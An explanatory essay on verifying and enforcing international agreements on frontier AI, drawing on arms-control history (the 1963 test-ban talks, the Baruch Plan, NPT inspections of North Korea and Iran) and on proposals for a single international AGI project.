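# International agreements on AI: verification, enforcement and the risk of misuse

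## What an agreement on AI must achieve, and what could go wrong with it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that states accept on how they and the companies in their jurisdiction build and use AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The mildest proposals would require states to tell each other about large projects, and the strictest would halt such projects.

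An international agreement on AI involves three separate tasks. The first is getting states to join, especially the few that lead the field, because a limit that binds only the others does not restrain the most advanced AI. The second is verification, in which one party (the "verifier") checks whether another (the "prover") is keeping the agreement. The third is enforcement, which covers what the other parties do about a breach, from suspending the violator's benefits to imposing sanctions or using force. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next, since inspectors can detect a violation that no government wants to punish.

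An agreement too weak to check or enforce fails in the obvious way, since cheats gain and honest parties leave. Strength brings a different danger. A body that can enter any data centre, read its records and punish its owner holds powers that somebody may want for another purpose. Misuse of oversight means the use of such a body's powers, data or tools for ends outside its mandate. It takes at least three forms:

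- **Espionage.** The CIA penetrated the international weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount.
- **Repression.** A government puts an exiled critic on an international wanted list so that foreign police will arrest him.
- **Commercial gain.** An inspector carries a factory's process home to a competitor. Fear of this can do damage before anyone has stolen anything. Disputes over commercial confidentiality helped to sink the talks on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*.

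An agreement on AI needs a body that is strong enough to catch and stop violators but would be of little use to anyone who took control of it, and it is difficult to achieve both.

### Why the rules are about chips and data centres

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its outputs. Inference runs the finished model to produce those outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if it ran continuously for a hundred days. A run of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, which makes compute attractive to people drafting rules.

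Outsiders can measure much less about an AI model than about a missile or a data centre. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts models with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had identical first stages, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the missiles apart by their neutron signatures, but a model's weights and code give off no comparable signal of what the model will do. A data centre draws power, needs cooling and depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, adds that a large training run leaves evidence before the model is complete.

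Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres with a separate, mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations. Other designs rerun a sample of declared work on trusted machines (recomputation) or record the data passing through cables (network taps). The researchers are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons, where the political barriers are severe.

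Compute is still only a proxy for capability, though. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, so a run below the limit may produce a system that the limit was meant to prevent. Developers can also add capability at inference, without a new training run to declare, by letting a model compute for longer on each problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, rejects the whole approach as a category error. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs (compute, chip factories, talent, energy), whereas arms control was designed to count and cap weapons. This is a strong objection to any treaty meant to cap capability. It has less force against an agreement meant only to give warning, because a state can learn something useful from a rival's large training run even if the FLOP count is only a rough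 guide to the resulting system's capability.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if the others catch it, and faces a chance p of detection. Its expected return from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. That is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40, so the verifier needs only a better than 25% chance of detecting a violation.

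A modest monthly chance of detection also adds up over time. If a verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a violation in any month, it has about a 72% chance of detecting it within a year (1 − 0.9^12). This assumes that each month's chance is independent of the others. A site that inspectors missed in January because it was well hidden is probably still well hidden in June, in which case the true figure is lower. A violation that needs only three months faces a 27% chance of detection, barely above the threshold, and by then the model exists and its owner can copy it. As Daley says, detection at that stage provides information but no warning.

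The larger problem is that the formula takes as given both G, the gain from cheating, and L, the loss from being caught. If a state believes that a lead in AI would be decisive, G might be 1,000 instead of 10, and with L still at 30 the verifier would need a 97% chance of detection. If nobody is willing to punish cheating, L might be 1, and a G of 10 would then require a 91% chance. If L is 0, no verifier is good enough. These two problems, which better sensors can't fix, can also occur together, since a state with a decisive lead may be one that others no longer dare to punish.

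The formula also leaves out the risks that monitoring poses to a state that complies with the agreement.

### Why arms control is rare

That fear is the subject of Coe and Vaynman's article, which starts by asking why arms control deals are so rare. Arms races are expensive for both sides (the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and both would be better off with a deal that reached the same balance of power without the spending. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can always prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspectors, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

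Their answer is the transparency–security trade-off: access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal what a rival could exploit. In their model one state can arm in secret while another watches. In each period the first state may spend k on a covert effort that succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. A deal can deter this cheating only if

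δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the surplus that the deal creates compared with its collapse, W is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheat, V is what the cheat gets under punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from the attempt. The logic is the same as in the simpler formula, but the loss is now specified as the end of a valuable deal.

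The inequality sets a minimum for τ, called the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because wider access also reveals other information to the monitoring side, and beyond some point that side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If deterrence takes a 60% chance of detection, but access becomes dangerous once it gives a 40% chance, the two sides will not agree, however sincerely both want to stop.

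Coe and Vaynman find a trade-off between verification and secrecy in arms control between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards without anyone's permission. They reached no limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it wanted to hide this. Careful design can ease the trade-off, as it did in the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor for one missile plant that would reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

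Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. In a 2026 book, Vaynman emphasizes domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, which can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. The INF Treaty fits both explanations, since Moscow reassessed the risk of inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the rival powers agreed on the aim but disagreed about how to verify it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States had already reduced its demand from 12–20 visits a year to 8–10.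 By February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev maintained that three would be enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an outline of the US documentary record. Informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, made the dispute worse. The Soviets apparently came away believing that Washington would settle for two to four visits, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

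In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon, Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. He was still willing to accept automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, but American scientists had already judged the two or three on offer far too few. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspections. They left out underground tests, which continued for three more decades. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, concludes that the treaty made underground tests routine and so contributed to the arms race.

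Scholars disagree about how far fear of espionage blocked a nuclear test ban. Coe and Vaynman's appendix quotes a top-secret paper, prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, according to which Moscow's main worry was that access to its territory might reveal targets for a strike on its forces. This is an American reading of Soviet motives, and the paper also mentions a second one, dislike of any outside authority on Soviet soil. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, emphasizes instead that the proposed figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than seismologists' findings. Opponents of a ban could always raise the standard by citing some hypothetical evasion, such as muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block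 a deal only because the trade-off between transparency and security keeps the other side from offering enough access to satisfy them.

The numbers slightly support Gallagher, since it is hard to see what a seventh visit would have revealed that the first three would not. But Khrushchev's retreat to zero visits seems more consistent with a fear of spying.

### Why a better monitor may also leak more

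Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint technical body monitor it. One of his three warnings concerns the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting national security. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks how technology with both civilian and military uses shapes cooperation. In Daley's summary, a missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A data centre falls somewhere between, because it is easy to see but one cluster may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. A monitor who checks the workload may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are.

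He also warns that as monitoring improves, the same analysis that detects a forbidden run can extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. Even a series of totals may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The prover must also consider what future AI could infer from data the verifier stores today. Like Gallagher, he warns that how much verification is adequate is a political decision rather than a technical one.

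Daley's own contribution is to argue that fear of leaks and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. Fear of leaks leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of leaks. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder. This is an argument from analogy, and nobody has yet observed such a loop in an AI agreement. The argument also depends on how much a monitor must see. Daley wants systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the party being checked audit what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that it is conjecture whether such systems can work against a hostile state.

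He cautions that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," and no engineering can change that. Two states may both want warning if each expects the race to go on and neither expects a small lead to last, but a state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to give warning. Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful theoretical result. They show that if monitoring exposed no secrets, a deal would be viable however great the temptation to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of the race and could share the saving. But their proof assumes the rival can offer the leader enough to make stopping worthwhile, and a government that expects lasting dominance may not think any offer is enough.

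For the oversight bodies that states have already built, the historical record can show who joined and why, what the verifier checked, what followed a breach, and who misused the body's powers or what prevented misuse. For AI, the answers to these questions still come largely from proposals and early experiments.

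## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and proposals for one international AI project

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what those plants produced. This proposal, called the Baruch Plan after the American delegate who presented it, never came into force, so there is no record of inspections, breaches or abuse under it. But its drafters had to work out what a government might do with dangerous plants that it hosts but does not control, and some proposals for AI raise the same problem.

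### Why inspection was not enough

The idea of ownership came from five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power agency. Historians usually call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, whose committee supervised it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain that they first considered the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check compliance. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

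Part of the difficulty was technical. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for bombs, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to catch diversions from lawful activity. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary police work. Less able ones would miss new methods, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. The consultants put more weight on the political difficulty. While nations owned the plants, each would suspect its rivals of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

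Their remedy was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and dangerous plants, and do its own research on explosives so that nobody knew more than it did. Nations would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal. An inspector who found one would not need to prove what its owner intended. The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make atomic energy on a large scale without uranium.

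The Authority's plants would still be on national territory. Barnard and colleagues did not expect guards to protect the plants from seizure, since any UN force would be little more than a token against the host nation's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over similar ones on theirs. They also considered limits on the Authority. If it suspected a hidden plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might have to present its evidence to an outside body such as the International Court, which could then ask the host nation for access.

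### What Baruch added

President Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. He chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman he trusted to defend American interests, to present the plan.

Baruch kept the Authority, though he would have let it manage some dangerous facilities without owning them. In his speech, the text of which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded swift and certain punishment for offences that included seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, but Baruch insisted that in atomic matters "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He was concerned about time, because a nation that seized a plant might have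 a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the nations had set the punishments for violations. The consultants had left the timing open as a decision of high policy.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a draft convention that banned atomic weapons. It would have required states to destroy their stocks within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). He wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", as the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet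 Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

The Baruch Plan may never have had a chance. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. The cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, do show some change in the Soviet position. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. The proposal could have been a real concession or better public relations. The American administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control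 of Powerful Technology* (2021). They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

### Who goes first

The order of the steps would have been a problem even if both governments had been sincere. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, as Gromyko asked, and the talks on control had then failed, it would have faced the Soviet army in Europe with only its conventional forces, which were rapidly demobilising. OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information, gives this danger as the reason for the American refusal. The Soviet bomb programme would meanwhile have continued unseen.

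The American order of steps left the Soviet Union exposed instead. Barnard and colleagues insisted that control of raw materials come first, which meant admitting foreign geologists and handing over uranium. Moscow would have lost the secrecy of its territory and the material for its own bomb while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States would have had to share knowledge early on, but Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures would shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by at most one year. To reassure Americans, the consultants added that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, which must have alarmed Moscow.

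Negotiators often deal with such fears by splitting an exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. The American plan tied stockpile reductions to successive stages of control, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But even a few bombs were a serious threat, so a cut from ten to five would have given little comfort to a country that had none and had just surrendered its uranium. By the time the last American bomb was due for destruction, the Soviet Union would have had almost nothing left to withhold if Washington changed its mind.

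The Soviet Union also had reason to worry about voting. Ten of the Commission's twelve members had just sided with Washington, so it could expect to lose most votes. In a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the plan an attempt to secure one country's monopoly. He accepted that the control body might decide some matters by majority, but insisted that sanctions remain subject to the veto. He argued that dropping the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the first violators. That was true, but it was a weak objection because the great powers were the states best able to build bombs.

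Baruch's demand to remove the veto probably did serious diplomatic harm, and the rule would have been of limited use. Without a veto, a majority could have ordered sanctions against the Soviet Union, but carrying them out might still have meant war. The consultants' safeguard against a country seizing the plants on its territory was that other countries would have plants too, which did not require a vote. Still, given what Gromyko later said about Stalin, giving way on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. States eventually settled for inspection without international ownership, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

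### One developer for the world

Proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people do, have revived the idea of international ownership. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy et al., 2023) proposes that a single institution conduct all research beyond a set level of capability, in one secure facility. A worldwide moratorium on training runs above a compute threshold would make such work illegal anywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and adds the kind of security governments use for military secrets, including an isolated network and staff clearances. It also presents MAGIC as a means of global democratic oversight.

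MAGIC follows the reasoning of 1946. If only one body may train the largest models, any other large training run is itself a violation, and nobody has to establish what the model was for. A body at the frontier of research would also be well placed to notice when the threshold had gone out of date. But MAGIC drops the consultants' protection against the host country. With only one facility, every other country would have to trust the host, as other nations had to trust the United States when all the bomb plants were American.

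Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear technology and AI that any attempt to revive the Baruch Plan for AI would have to address. States funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies build most AI and have already deployed it around the world. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops mattering. A government might therefore expect to gain far more from seizing an AI project than from seizing a reactor.

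In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought compares a single project with the alternatives and tentatively favours a single project led by a coalition of democracies. The main benefit would be that a developer without close competitors could pause for a few months at a dangerous point, such as an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It would also feel less pressure to build dangerous military applications. Government involvement could make model weights more secure than they are at private companies, although a project with many member states would be harder to secure than a purely American one.

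Forethought weighs these benefits against bureaucracy, less innovation and the concentration of power. The last seems by far the most serious, because a monopoly that ends the race also removes the rivals. If a would-be dictator seizes one of several developers, the others can use comparable systems to resist, but nobody can do so if there is only one developer. Forethought proposes sharing control among countries that fear one another enough to demand checks. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes a developer that is open to investors worldwide and works within a framework set by a government. It argues that this is more practical than an international consortium, especially if AGI is close.

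### Would the safeguards bind the host?

Forethought models its project on Intelsat, the consortium that states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, about twelve times the compute of the hundred-day run described earlier. Countries that refused to stop frontier training would lose all AI-related trade. By joining, the United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and the other members would gain some control over AGI.

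The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders would together hold 15%, and countries in good standing would hold 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Four founders could therefore block a deployment that the United States wanted.

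The other members could not make Washington do anything, however. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix counts enforcement as a major decision, and the other members together can never hold more than 48% of the shares. The United States could therefore veto its own punishment, a privilege Baruch wanted to take from the great powers. The draft treaty also leaves out the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed to pass major decisions alone.

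Besides voting rules, Forethought designed two technical safeguards specifically against an American takeover. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of six founders. This should protect a stored model well, but a running model is harder to protect because, with present methods, the chips have to work on decrypted weights. A host that controls the building could try to copy the weights while the model runs, so split custody also requires hardware that can resist tampering by a government with time and good laboratories.

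The other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding countries could access. If a switch waits for a stop signal, the host could defeat it by cutting the cable. Chips that shut down unless they keep receiving permission from abroad would be harder to capture, but any founder able to withhold permission could then stop the project to extract a favour.

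*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes checks inside the organisation, including specialised auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the managers, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. The auditors and monitors might well expose a director who was diverting compute to a private purpose, but they could do little if the host government seized the project by force.

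Dispersal is the one safeguard that could still work after a seizure. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, which resembles the balance of 1946. The balance is uneven, because the eight other founders would have to pool their sites to match the American half, and they would also need a usable copy of the weights. Each additional site also gives thieves another target. The other founders would still have leverage through the chip supply chain, since the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to the United States. But an embargo works slowly, and a government that had just seized half of the world's most advanced AI project might expect to need only a few months.

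## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, left nuclear plants in national hands and relied on inspectors to check them, an arrangement the American consultants of 1946 had judged hopeless. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states had founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it to make weapons. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Most of this work is uneventful, but the two best-known breaches led to a North Korean bomb and air strikes on Iran.

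### An unequal treaty that nearly everyone joined

The NPT has two classes of member. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits members to share it. All members also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

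Most states gave up little by promising not to build nuclear weapons. They had no means of building a bomb, and a treaty made it less likely that their neighbours would build one. States that did have the means needed more persuasion. West Germany and Japan could rely on American promises to defend them, which weakened the case for a bomb of their own. The United States and the Soviet Union, which usually disagreed, put forward identical drafts in 1967, and each then pressed its own allies to accept the treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while pursuing a weapons programme. Soon afterwards it gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, because the United States had threatened to reconsider their alliance. The Soviet Union got North Korea to join in 1985 by promising it power reactors.

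States have not always kept their security promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014.

About 190 states now belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that Israel admits inspectors to its Soreq research centre but not to the strategic parts of its programme (The New Arab, *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*).

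The membership figure somewhat overstates the treaty's success, since India, Pakistan and Israel, which all wanted a bomb, stayed out. The promise of disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors, and none of the five nuclear powers has disarmed. South Korea's case does suggest that the treaty could change a government's course when a superpower backed it. But the superpowers were restraining other countries, while most proposals on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders in AI themselves, who would have much less reason to press for compliance.

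### Counting plutonium

Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then check each plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. A small gap may be only measurement error, but in a big plant the error itself is alarmingly large. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error has an uncertainty of 80 kg.

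The IAEA judges such gaps by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction). Some critics think these figures are too high, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should notice a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

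Sampling is efficient because a bomb requires a minimum amount of nuclear material. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed canisters, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A government that needs 8 kg for a bomb has to empty eight of them. Inspectors who open 25 canisters at random have a 91% chance of finding at least one empty canister. If one canister were enough for a bomb, they would have only a 25% chance of detecting the theft.

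Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A seal shows if somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of uranium particles too small to see. A few particles enriched to 60% would contradict a declaration that a plant had never gone above 5%.

The IAEA checks a state's declarations against measurements by the agency's inspectors and outside information such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes the system's effectiveness to this cross-checking. To avoid detection, a government that falsifies its accounts must also make them consistent with the swab samples, the camera footage and whatever its suppliers have published.

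### Looking for what nobody declared

Material accounting can show that declared uranium is where it should be, but it cannot detect a plant that the state did not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can take swabs there. The host may use managed access, shielding commercial or other secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The protocol is in force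 in more than 140 states.

Without the Additional Protocol, inspectors can usually vouch only for the material that a state has declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) warns that until Iran applies the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. But joining is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to join, and Iran was able to stop applying the protocol when it chose.

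### North Korea: caught early, armed anyway

North Korea did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, more than six years after joining the NPT. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

The inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only once. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so the ratio between them shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same work. American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

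The IAEA's 35-state board found North Korea in breach in April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, but China opposed sanctions and none were imposed. Inspectors had taken about a year to detect the false declaration, and North Korea had lost almost nothing.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how it had used the fuel, and the United States considered bombing the site. That October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and that the IAEA would monitor the freeze.

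The freeze held for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it does not require a departing member to dismantle what it has built. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

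Better instruments would not have changed much in North Korea. Its artillery could reach Seoul, so a military strike might have started a war, and China would not support strong sanctions. The 1994 deal delayed the plutonium programme for longer than the Security Council did, but it rewarded a violator for stopping.

### Iran: from a working deal to two wars

Iran's case reached the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. Inspectors would apply the Additional Protocol and monitor the workshops that made centrifuges. In exchange Iran got relief from sanctions.

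The agreement included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to lapse ten years after the parties adopted the deal, and this "snapback" would expire with it.

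Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The earlier formula for deterrence explains this quite well. The penalty for being caught was supposed to be the loss of sanctions relief, but the United States had already taken most of that relief away while Iran was complying.

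On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the IAEA, the finding concerned "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The finding was narrower than an accusation of building a bomb, and Grossi told CNN a week later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, treats the absence of evidence of military diversion as confirmation that the programme is peaceful. But the board had also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and inspectors who lack access will often have no evidence either way.

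Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, shortly before it was due to expire, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. Russia and China called the procedure legally flawed. The snapback's design kept a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but it could not make governments apply sanctions they considered invalid.

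Diplomacy nearly restored inspections twice. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting both the bombed and the intact sites. Iran let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities at least once, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. But it declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a wider war that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

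In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA expected to resume inspections, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The memorandum envisaged diluting Iran's enriched uranium on Iranian soil under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the Persian version of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

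Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that on 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

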